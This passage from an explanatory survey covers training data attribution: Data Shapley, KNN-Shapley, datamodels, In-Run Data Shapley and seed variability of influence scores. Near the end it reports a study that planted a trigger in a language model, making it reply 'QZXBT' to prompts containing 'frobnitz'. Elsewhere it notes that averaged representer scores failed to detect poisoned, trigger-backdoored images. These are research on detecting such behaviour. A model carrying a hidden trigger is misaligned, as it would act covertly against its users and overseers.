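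The next experiments used patient records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict whether someone would be diagnosed with breast or skin cancer. For each disease, Ghorbani and Zou trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 patients, half of whom later received the diagnosis, with 285 measurements per patient. The models were only 68.7% accurate for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, compared with 50% for guessing.

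They then removed patients in order of value, retraining after each removal. Accuracy fell when they removed the highest-value patients first, but rose when they started with the lowest-value patients. They calculated the values on one set of 1,000 patients and measured accuracy on another, so the improvement did not come simply from fitting the values to the test data.

The researchers also used the values to choose new patients. They trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the measurements and diagnosis, then applied it to 2,000 candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted values improved accuracy faster than adding candidates at random, while adding those with the lowest did not help.

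In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 assessment centres that had supplied the records. For colon cancer, with 3,180 training patients, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They suggested that this was because age predicted colon cancer in the data as a whole but had no significant relationship with it in Nottingham. But the centres averaged only about 145 training patients each, so a test at one centre could easily have missed an ordinary relationship.

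A centre's value also depended on the model, not just on the quality of its records. Ghorbani and Zou ranked the 22 centres using three kinds of model for each of ten cancers. The average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests, 0.42 between random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and 0.32 between nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression. For one cancer, this last correlation was −0.17.

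Finally, the researchers used values to adapt models to a different kind of data. They trained a skin-lesion classifier on 1,155 pictures from an image search, then valued each picture by its contribution to accuracy on 400 expert-labelled medical images. Removing pictures with negative values and giving more weight to those with high values raised accuracy on a separate set of medical images from 29.6% to 37.8%. In a similar test of gender classification from photographs, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. Part of these gains may come from using labelled images from the new setting, which the original models did not have.

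Ghorbani and Zou considered the values more useful for the insight they give into data, and did not propose paying people exactly according to them.

### An exact method for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers without sampling, in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*. They define the utility for a single validation case as the number of its K nearest training examples that share its label, divided by K.

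The method sorts the N training examples from nearest to farthest. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the ith nearest example has the correct label and 0 if not. The farthest example has the value $c_N/N$. The method then works inwards, computing each value from the one before:

$$\phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The formula works because examples i and i + 1 are adjacent in the ranking, so swapping one for the other in a subset rarely changes the utility. The swap matters only if exactly one of them has the correct label and fewer than K closer examples are already in the subset. Under the Shapley weights, the number of closer examples in the subset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so the chance that it is below K is min(K, i)/i.

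Suppose K is 1 and there are three training examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are right, wrong and right. The farthest example's value is 1/3. The middle one's value is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest one's is −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These add up to 1, the utility of the full set. The middle example does harm in only one of the six possible orders, when it is added after the farthest example and before the nearest, and replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

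The slowest step is sorting, which takes time proportional to N log N. For a single validation case, Jia and colleagues valued 60,000 small photographs in 0.78 seconds, a million in 11 seconds and 10 million in 203 seconds. An approximate search for the nearest examples cut the time for 10 million to 44 seconds. The approximation works because distant examples have tiny values. With K = 1, considering only the nearest ten examples keeps every error below 0.1.

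Later versions improved on the original. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) introduced a utility that better reflects the classifier's performance. This utility takes no more time to compute and was better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) reduced the computation to linear time.

The method is fast enough to be an attractive substitute for valuing data in other models directly, but its values may not carry over to them. Jia and colleagues ran it on features from deep networks, where nearest-neighbour classifiers were often nearly as accurate as logistic regression. Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar values, however, and the values agreed only weakly between models in the UK Biobank experiment.

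*Local Shapley* applies a related idea to other models. It assumes that only a small part of the training data affects each prediction, restricts the game to those examples, and reuses trained models where it can.

### Learning to predict the values

*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes a newer approach and trains a neural network to predict Shapley values. This network, the explainer, takes a query and a label and produces a value for every training example. Valuing the data for a new query then takes one pass through the explainer, with no retraining.

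Sun and colleagues train the explainer without using any true Shapley values. They can do this because Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem. Among all values that add up to the correct total, they are the ones whose sums over each subset best match the subsets' utilities, given particular weights. Sun and colleagues repeatedly draw a random subset of the training data, train a model on it, and measure the model's confidence in the given label for the query. They then adjust the explainer so that its values for the examples in the subset have a sum closer to the gain in confidence over having no data.

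They tested the method on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using only 100 training images at a time because the computation needed to train the explainer rises steeply with the number of images. For the digits, the whole process took 2,353 seconds, compared with 15,731 for Data Shapley. FreeShap, which uses a mathematical approximation of the network instead of retraining it, took 1,628 seconds.

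To judge the values, Sun and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest values for a query, retrained, and measured the loss on that query. A higher loss suggests that the removed images mattered more. The loss on digits was 4.01 for Fast-DataShapley, 1.06 for FreeShap and 0.50 for Data Shapley.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the methods were estimating different things. The competing methods valued training data for accuracy on the whole test set, while Fast-DataShapley valued it for the particular query. A method's score also depends more on finding the query's category than on ranking individual images. Each of the ten categories had ten training images, so removing the top 10% could delete a whole category. A simplified version of Fast-DataShapley, which treats each category as a single player, produced an even higher loss of 5.16.

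*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) also trains a network to predict data values, but it trains on rough estimates, which are orders of magnitude faster to produce than accurate ones. The network can still learn the underlying values if the errors in the estimates average out to zero.

Language models are too large to retrain so many times. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides current valuation methods for these models into efficient approximations, many based on gradients, and substitutes that require no training, such as asking a language model to judge how valuable an example is.

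## How are influence scores and game-theoretic values related?

If each training example adds a fixed amount to the utility, whatever else is in the training set, then its marginal contribution is the same for every subset. The leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are all weighted averages of marginal contributions, so they are equal in this case. Wang and Jia include this in one of their axioms, which gives an example the value c if it adds c to every subset.

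These values can therefore differ only when examples interact, meaning that one example's contribution depends on which others are present.

### One formula for three values

The previous section described semivalues by building a random subset that includes each of the other examples with probability t. The expected marginal contribution of example i to such a subset is

$$V_i(t)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\bigl[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\bigr].$$

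Setting t to 1 gives the leave-one-out effect, which influence functions approximate, and setting it to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. The average over all t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 V_i(t)\,dt.$$

This is true because we can produce a random joining order by giving each example a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When an example arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t. Averaging over the example's arrival time is therefore the same as averaging over all joining orders.

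The formula comes from the multilinear extension of a game, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) describes this extension as the expected utility when each example j joins independently with probability $x_j$. $V_i(t)$ is the rate at which this expected utility changes with $x_i$ when all the probabilities equal t.

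An influence function is also a rate of change at the full dataset, but with respect to an example's weight in the training loss, so it only approximates the leave-one-out effect. The expected utility is linear in each probability, so its slope at t = 1 gives the exact effect.

The formula also explains why training examples 2 and 6 in the three-number model had equal Shapley values and equal Banzhaf values. The difference between their expected contributions, $V_2(t) - V_6(t)$, is 4(1 − 2t), so the 2 is more valuable in small subsets and the 6 in large ones. The Banzhaf values are equal because this difference is zero at t = 1/2, and the Shapley values are equal because it averages to zero over all t.

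*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) samples the integral, and *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes the same approach for valuing whole datasets. For each sample, the method picks a random t, draws a subset with inclusion probability t, and measures one marginal contribution.

### One useful example in three copies

Suppose a training set contains three copies of one useful example, and the utility is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. A copy raises the utility only when the other two are absent. If each of those is included independently with probability t, the copy's expected contribution is (1 − t)². This equals 0 at t = 1 (the leave-one-out effect), 1/4 at t = 1/2 (the Banzhaf value), and 1/3 when averaged uniformly over t from 0 to 1 (the Shapley value).

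These figures differ because the three values divide interactions differently. The utility here equals the number of copies present, minus the number of pairs present, plus 1 if all three are present. Marichal and Mathonet show that any utility function can be split in this way into contributions from individual examples and interactions among pairs, triples and larger groups. The table shows how much of an interaction among k examples counts towards each example's value.

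| Value | Share of the interaction | Value per copy | Total for three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | All of it | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{k-1}$ | 1 − 1 + 1/4 = 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley | 1/k | 1 − 1 + 1/3 = 1/3 | 1 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values both assign half of the interaction between two examples to each example, so the values differ only when three or more examples interact. They were equal in the earlier game with three clients because the only interaction was between the two clients with the same data.

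The gap widens with more copies. With ten, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/10 and the total is still 1, while each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 and the total is only about 0.02.

### Fitting a datamodel

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a model's output on one query from which examples were in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used linear functions, which give each training example a weight and add up the weights of the examples present, plus a constant. They fitted the weights in three steps:

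1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its margin on the query, which is the raw score for the correct category minus the highest score for any other.
3. Find the weights that best predict the margins, using least squares with a penalty on large weights.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train about 40,000 a day. They used the same classifiers to fit a datamodel for each of the 60,000 images in the training and test sets. Without a penalty, a fit to all 300,000 classifiers made less accurate predictions for new subsets than the best penalised fit to 10,000.

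The predicted margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 models per subset. This correlation was calculated across many images, so part of it comes from differences between easy and hard images, which the constants alone could capture. But Ilyas and colleagues also found a strong linear relationship for individual images.

They then tested whether datamodels could predict the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 chosen images from the full training set. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. They also used the datamodels to find small groups of training images that particular predictions depended on. For a fifth of the 300 test images examined, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to cause a misclassification. The best competing method would have removed more than 600.

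### Why the weights approximate Banzhaf values

Suppose we include each example in the training subset independently with probability t. The least-squares weight of example i is then the average output with i present minus the average output with i absent. The other examples have the same chance of appearing in both cases, so this difference is $V_i(t)$.

At t = 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value, with the model's output on the query as the utility. Marichal and Mathonet credit this result to Hammer and Holzman (1992). Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues proved the more general version for datamodels in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022).

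An exact match requires independent inclusion, an unpenalised fit with a constant term, and enough models for sampling error and training noise to average out. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues don't meet all these conditions. First, their subsets have a fixed size, so examples aren't included independently. If every example were worth the same amount, every half of the data would give the same output, and a fit could set all the weights to zero and use the constant to account for the whole output. Fits to fixed-size subsets can therefore measure how examples differ in worth, but not the worth they have in common.

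Second, Ilyas and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute weights. Saunshi and colleagues show that, when each training example is included independently, this penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, which sets the smallest ones to zero and keeps the rest in the same order.

Interactions account for all the error in the best linear fit. Saunshi and colleagues give an upper limit on this error, based on how similar a model's outputs are when it trains on two different random subsets. Their similarity measure was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 test examples, on a scale where 1 means no error. But a high score does not show that the individual weights are accurate, because it may only mean that the output hardly depends on the choice of data. A constant output, for example, also scores 1.

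The fraction of data in each subset affects which relationships a datamodel can find. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an ordinary picture of a plane against a blue sky. A large subset nearly always contains enough similar pictures that no single one has much effect. Smaller subsets can reveal the effect of these pictures as a group. Larger subsets work better for an unusual picture whose classification depends on only a few training images.

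This also affects how to interpret the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which usually tests predictions on random halves of the data. The best linear predictions for that test come from values at about t = 1/2, while influence functions estimate values at t = 1. Influence scores could therefore match every leave-one-out effect exactly and still have a low LDS. In the example with three copies, the leave-one-out effects are all zero, so they can't predict which subsets have a utility of 0.

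*DsDm* (2024) notes that direct regression gives the correct weights with enough trained models, but that training so many takes too much computation. Researchers therefore often estimate the weights from gradients, using methods such as TRAK. *Small-to-Large Generalization* found that smaller models could reduce the computation further. On ImageNet, TRAK scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller than the target predicted its outputs with an LDS of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the target itself.

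### Treating a training step as a game

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, a way to calculate Shapley values without retraining. It treats each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in that step's batch. The utility of a subset of the batch is how much the loss on a validation example would fall if the step used only that subset's gradients.

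Let $g_i$ be the gradient of training example i, and let g′ and H be the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss, all at the current parameters. Let η be the learning rate divided by the batch size. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, so a second-order approximation of the utility is

$$U(S)\approx \eta\,g'\cdot\sum_{i\in S}g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}g_i^{\top}Hg_j.$$

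The first term is a sum of separate contributions, so every semivalue gives example i the value $\eta\,g'\cdot g_i$. TracIn adds up this quantity over training, so its full version, which uses every step, is a first-order approximation of In-Run Data Shapley.

The second term contains an interaction of $-\eta^2g_i^{\top}Hg_j$ for each pair of examples, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Adding the part that involves only example i gives

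$$\phi_i\approx\eta\,g'\cdot g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B}g_j.$$

The Banzhaf value is the same as the Shapley value here, because the approximation contains no interactions among three or more examples. Similar examples in a batch usually lower each other's values through the second term. An example's total value is the sum of its values over all the steps that used it.

In the earlier example of the three-number model, with two training steps and the query 5, the TracIn scores added up to 10.22, more than the actual fall in loss of 9.634. The second-order values are 0.849 for the 1, 2.030 for the 2 and 6.755 for the 6. They add up to exactly the fall in loss because a squared error has no terms above second order.

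Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training much slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by handling a layer's inputs and error signals separately, as LoGra does. The dot product of two gradients is the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. Ordinary training already computes the inputs and error signals, so the method only needs to add the validation example to the batch. On GPT-2, training processed 76.2 examples per second without valuation, 70.5 with first-order values and 34.4 with second-order values. Calculating first-order values directly reduced the speed to 4.2.

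### Experiments with In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues checked their approximations for single steps of GPT-2 against Shapley values estimated by adding training examples in random orders. The Spearman correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 0.79 at 0.005, a much higher learning rate than usual, so the approximations are accurate for one step of plain SGD. But they trained their language models with AdamW, so the approximations did not match the actual updates.

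In the main experiment, they valued text from the Pile, a large public collection of training data, by its effect on the loss on held-out Pile text. About 16% of the training text had negative second-order values. Some of it was clearly poor, including blank passages and long strings of meaningless numbers. After they removed the text with negative values, a new GPT-2 model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Using influence functions to choose which text to remove also helped, but slightly less. The saving does not account for the first run of 20,000 steps needed to calculate the values.

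The values also changed during training. For a passage of mathematical text, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Scientific papers from arXiv had by far the highest total value.

Another test used rewritten versions of training passages as queries and ranked about 320,000 passages by value. For a close paraphrase, the original passage ranked first. For a new text on a loosely similar topic, the original's average rank was about 142 with second-order In-Run Data Shapley values, 292 with influence functions and 20,917 with a method based on shared words. In-Run Data Shapley can therefore find connections that word matching misses, although this test used only three original passages.

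### What a single run leaves out

Like TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley ignores the effect that removing an example would have on later steps. In the three-number model, the second step starts from θ = 0.6 for every subset, even those without the 6. A real run without the 6 would start that step from θ = 0.2 if the batch size in the formula stayed at three.

Rerunning both steps for every subset gives Shapley values of 0.964, 2.089 and 6.580. These have the same total as the in-run values, but the value for the 1 is about 14% higher. The difference can become much larger in a long run. After the model converges, the in-run values keep growing in magnitude, as TracIn scores do, while the retraining values settle.

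In-run values also depend on the order of the data. If a model learns everything useful from the first of three copies of an example before it sees the others, the first copy gets nearly all the credit. The ordinary Shapley value averages over the orders in which examples can join the training set, so each copy gets a third of the credit. The interaction term does not correct this, because it only compares examples in the same batch.

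Wang and colleagues argue that people usually want to know about the specific model they trained, so the scores should reflect the order in which that model saw the data. They recommend retraining for questions about how data contributes to a learning procedure in general. But retraining is also ambiguous, because a learning rate that works well for the full dataset may work poorly for a small subset.

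They also compared the methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random mislabelled image as worse than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing scores 0.5. Second-order In-Run Data Shapley scored 0.680, Data Shapley with retraining 0.582 and datamodels 0.520. The two retraining methods used only 1,000 trained models, so their low scores may come from sampling error and training noise rather than from the values they estimate.

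## Do the scores stay the same when the model is trained again?

Scores for single examples can change almost completely when the model is retrained with a new seed, while scores for groups of examples tend to change less. The amount of change also depends on which random choices differ between runs, and on whether the scores measure the true effect or only estimate it. Estimates can be far more repeatable than the effects they estimate.

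### How noise hides a small effect

Suppose removing one example lowers a model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on average, and accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If someone trains one model with the example and one without it, the difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 points. That is 42 times the average effect, so the difference has the right sign only about 51% of the time.

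Averaging R runs with the example and R runs without it reduces the standard deviation of the difference, known as its standard error, to $0.3\sqrt{2/R}$. For the effect to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.005, which requires

$$R = 2\left(\frac{0.3}{0.005}\right)^2 = 7{,}200.$$

That makes 14,400 runs in total, and even then the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. The 7,200 runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but each additional example needs another 7,200 runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the rule that the number of models grows with 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

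Measuring the effect of removing a group of examples takes far fewer runs. If ten examples each had this effect and the effects added up, removing all ten would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, and 72 runs of each kind would be enough. For a hundred such examples, one run of each kind would be enough.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and that distribution depends on the training data. Retraining once without an example therefore compares a single draw from each of two distributions, one for training with the example and one for training without it.

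Some of the noise in accuracy comes from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports an experiment that split a test set in half and trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the network with the highest accuracy on the first half was no better than average on the second. Its seed had helped with particular test images but hadn't made it a better classifier overall. A larger test set would average out much of this noise, but that doesn't help someone measuring an example's influence on a single query.

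### Repeated measurements of true effects

Wang and Jia calculated leave-one-out effects and Shapley values for CIFAR-10 photographs five times, using a neural network's accuracy as the utility. Only the randomness in training changed between repeats. The average rank correlation between repeats was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values.

They also checked how many photographs stayed in the top k% across all five repeats. For every k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the photographs in the top k% stayed there, and the same was true of the bottom k%. If the five rankings were unrelated, about 6% of the photographs in the top half would stay there by chance.

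The correlations give a rough estimate of the noise. If each measured value is the photograph's average value plus independent noise, the correlation between two repeats is the share of the variance due to real differences between photographs. A correlation of 0.038 therefore means that the noise has about 25 times as much variance as the average values. The much lower noise-to-signal ratios from Vary and colleagues, 0.19 to 3.43, come from comparing random training subsets. These subsets differ in many examples, which together change a model far more than one example does.

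### Starting parameters and data order

Nguyen and colleagues separately studied two sources of randomness, the starting parameters and the order of the data. They used two datasets small enough to measure the effect of every training image on every test image. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 photographs for training and 500 for testing. They trained a two-layer network ten times on all the data and ten times without each training image. They kept the last five checkpoints of each run, so for each training image they had 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it.

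For each pair of images, they then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the training image had no average effect. A high p-value means noise could easily explain the difference. The table shows the average p-values for true leave-one-out effects and for two estimates, influence functions and the simpler Grad-Cos.

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Cos |
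|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Data order | 0.025 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting parameters | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Changing the starting parameters caused more noise than changing the data order. On the digits, nearly every training image had a consistent effect on every test image when all the runs started from the same parameters. The effects could be different with other starting parameters.

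The p-values are more useful for comparisons than as absolute figures. In a standard test, they would average 0.5 if no image had any effect, and less if some did. Their average of 0.692 suggests that this test overstates the noise, possibly because the runs with and without an image shared their starting parameters, but the test compared all the runs as if they were unrelated.

Larger models gave noisier results. With the starting parameters fixed, adding a third layer to the digit network raised the average p-value for leave-one-out effects from 0.025 to 0.370. The average was 0.786 for a pretrained vision transformer, a more complex image model, even though the researchers trained only about as many parameters as in the three-layer network.

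Nguyen and colleagues did find some pairs of images with consistent effects in most of their experiments, though such pairs were rare. They recommend using attribution only for these pairs. But finding them requires training the model repeatedly, which attribution methods are supposed to avoid.

### Estimates that are repeatable but wrong

In these experiments, Grad-Cos scores varied much less from one training run to the next than the true effects did, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as overconfidence. If an image's true effect changes between runs, an estimate that stays the same misses that change.

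*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* describes a similar pattern. Its experiments used a small network to tell apart two digits, with about 1,000 training images, or two letters, with about 800. For each of 200 queries, the researchers ranked the training images by influence, then repeated this after changing either the starting parameters or the order of the data. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between repeats.

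| Score | Digits, new starting parameters | Digits, new data order | Letters, new starting parameters | Letters, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.937 | 0.953 |
| Representer points | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.897 | 0.934 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.867 | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.882 |

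The leave-one-out runs with and without an image started from the same parameters, so each comparison measured how removing the image would have changed one particular run. These effects were almost unrelated to the effects in other runs. MAGIC's accurate predictions are compatible with this because they were for retraining with the original seed.

Influence functions computed with the exact inverse Hessian were as unstable as leave-one-out effects, and small changes in damping changed their scores a lot. The flat directions of the loss weigh heavily in these scores and may differ between runs. Heavy damping makes the scores more like a plain dot product of gradients, which had a correlation of 0.664 for digits and 0.909 for letters when the starting parameters changed. Influence functions can be stable in one study and unstable in another partly because researchers approximate and damp the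 curvature differently.

The last three methods probably have high correlations because they mostly measure how similarly the network processes two images. That similarity can be about the same in two networks trained on the same images, even if removing an image would affect the networks differently.

We can separate repeatability from accuracy by writing a score from one run as

$$s_i = \tau_i + b_i + e_i.$$

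Here τ is the true average effect of example i, b is an error that is the same in every run, and e is noise that changes from run to run. If the three are unrelated across examples, then

$$\text{correlation between runs}=\frac{\sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{correlation with the true effect}=\frac{\sigma_\tau}{\sqrt{\sigma_\tau^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

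A constant error raises the correlation between runs and lowers the correlation with the true effects. Suppose the variance is 1 for the true effects, 8 for the constant errors and 1 for the noise. The scores then have a correlation of 0.9 between runs but only 0.32 with the true effects. A direct measurement has no constant error, but if its noise has a variance of 25, its correlation is 0.04 between runs and 0.2 with the true effects. The first method's correlation between runs is more than twenty times as high, though the method is only modestly more accurate.

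Averaging also doesn't remove error that is the same in every run. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* tested representer points, which compare the features in a network's last layer. Averaging over 20 models raised their correlation between repeats on the letters from 0.857 to 0.939, but the averaged scores failed to pick out images that the researchers had poisoned with a hidden trigger and a wrong label. For leave-one-out effects on the digits, averaging raised the correlation only from 0.050 to 0.130.

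Two rankings can correlate highly overall and still disagree about which images belong at the top. When the starting parameters changed, only 56% of the digit images and 63% of the letter images in the top tenth of TracIn's ranking stayed there. Someone who used the top tenth as a training set would therefore have chosen a substantially different set with each seed.

Researchers still often lack the computing power to check whether the scores stay the same when a model is trained again. For that reason, Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed in their 2026 comparison of attribution methods on language models. They note that influence functions are sensitive to randomness in training.

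### Scores for groups and sources

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching*, sort the training data into clusters and attribute the model's behaviour to those clusters rather than to single examples, because one example makes so little difference.

Grouping can also make estimates more repeatable. Averaging m individual scores reduces the error by a factor of √m if their errors are independent. The benefit is smaller if the groups are alike, because averaging then also removes most of the real differences in the scores.

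In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They trained it on 5,000 artificial classification tasks and recorded the mechanisms used to generate each one, such as adding missing values or a misleading shortcut. They ranked the individual tasks by score, then ranked the mechanisms by the average score of their tasks. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between repeats for each ranking.

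| Method | Single tasks | Generating mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but only slightly. The paper's introduction gives lower figures of 0.82 and 0.86, apparently for influence functions, without explaining the difference.

These correlations are much higher than those for single images, but they come from an easier test. Each task is a small dataset, so even the "single" scores describe groups of examples. The repeats were also a mixture of "seed and checkpoint variants", and two checkpoints from the same run have much more in common than two separately trained models. The correlations measure how well the estimates agree with each other, not how well they match the effects of retraining.

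Bouadi and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They measured performance on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Removing the tenth of tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered performance by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for a random tenth. Removing the tenth that representation similarity ranked highest raised performance by 0.002. These differences are small and may be partly noise, but they give no sign that representation similarity identified the tasks that mattered, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.70 between repeats.

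In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) scored training passages by their influence on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. They found that the top-ranked passages "remain highly consistent across seeds" for models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They describe this as a test of randomness "in the pipeline". That could mean the random sequences that define the behaviour or the sampling used to estimate curvature, so the result is weak evidence about whether the rankings would stay the same if the models were trained again.

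The researchers' retraining experiments are better evidence that the scores were useful, but these involved large groups of passages. For the smallest model, the researchers selected 100,000 of about a million passages. Masking these during training slowed the formation of an induction head, while masking the same number of random passages had almost no effect.

### A test with reinforcement learning

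In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The behaviour was replying with the code word "QZXBT" to prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz". The model first learned the association from ten examples. Then, early in reinforcement learning, half of the responses could earn a bonus reward if they contained the code word.

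The true effect of the rewarded responses as a group was consistent. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing them and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced the code word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses at random did not change that share on any seed.

Estimates for individual responses were much less consistent. Nautiyal generated new responses from a saved checkpoint and tested whether a score based on gradient direction could separate those with the code word from those without it. The figures below give the chance that a response with the code word scores higher than one without it, after adjusting for each response's fluency, as measured by the model. Guessing would give 0.5.

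| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Nautiyal decided in advance that gradient direction had to clearly beat both guessing and gradient size, which does not depend on the behaviour. It did not do so on any of the three seeds. It came close on seed 1, but the confidence interval was 0.152 wide, just over the limit of 0.15, so the result counted as inconclusive.

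The results could change even without retraining. A second set of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint lowered the figure for gradient direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. Some of the differences between seeds in the table may therefore come from the choice of responses. The confidence intervals don't account for this variation, because each one uses a single set of responses.

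Another result was consistent across seeds but misleading. When Nautiyal scored whole training steps, giving every response in a step the same score, about 40% of the top-ranked responses on each seed had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone did about as well. Both methods mostly separated steps that had changed the model from steps that had not. Among the early steps that had changed it, neither did better than chance.

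Nautiyal found a more specific signal on all three seeds by comparing the gradient for the code word alone with a target gradient built from places where the code word occurred in the model's real responses. The cosine similarity of the two gradients was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The signal is probably hard to detect in the gradient of a whole response because the code word makes up only a small part of it. Grouping therefore makes scores more stable when the members share an effect, but it can hide an effect that comes from only a few words.

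## What should be estimated when training is random?

The effect of removing a training example can change with the random seed, so anyone estimating it has to choose among the average effect over seeds, the effect for one fixed seed, and the change in the whole distribution of outcomes.

The following invented figures show how the targets differ. Someone trains a classifier using four random seeds, with and without a particular training example, and records the probability that each model gives to the right answer on one query.

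| Seed | With the example | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | +30 |
| 2 | 62% | 32% | −30 |
| 3 | 58% | 78% | +20 |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 24.5 | |

The average effect, which is zero here, describes the training procedure and is the best guess for a new model whose seed nobody has chosen yet. The fixed-seed effect describes a single model, such as the one from seed 1, which would have been 30 points better without the example. The distribution also shows that removing the example makes the result of training much less predictable.

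The average effect can be worked out from the effects for each seed, but neither the average nor the distribution of outcomes is enough to work out those separate effects. If removing a different example swapped the outcomes for seeds 2 and 3, both models would change by 4 points, but the distribution would stay the same.

### Error that no method can remove

Ilyas and Engstrom explain the choice between the average and a fixed seed by splitting the error of a prediction into two parts. Let f(**w**) be the output of a model trained with example weights **w**, and let $\hat f(\mathbf{w})$ be the predicted output. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

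$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(\mathbf{w})-f(\mathbf{w}))^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\bigl(\hat f(\mathbf{w})-\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\bigr)^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(\mathbf{w})-\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})])^2\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

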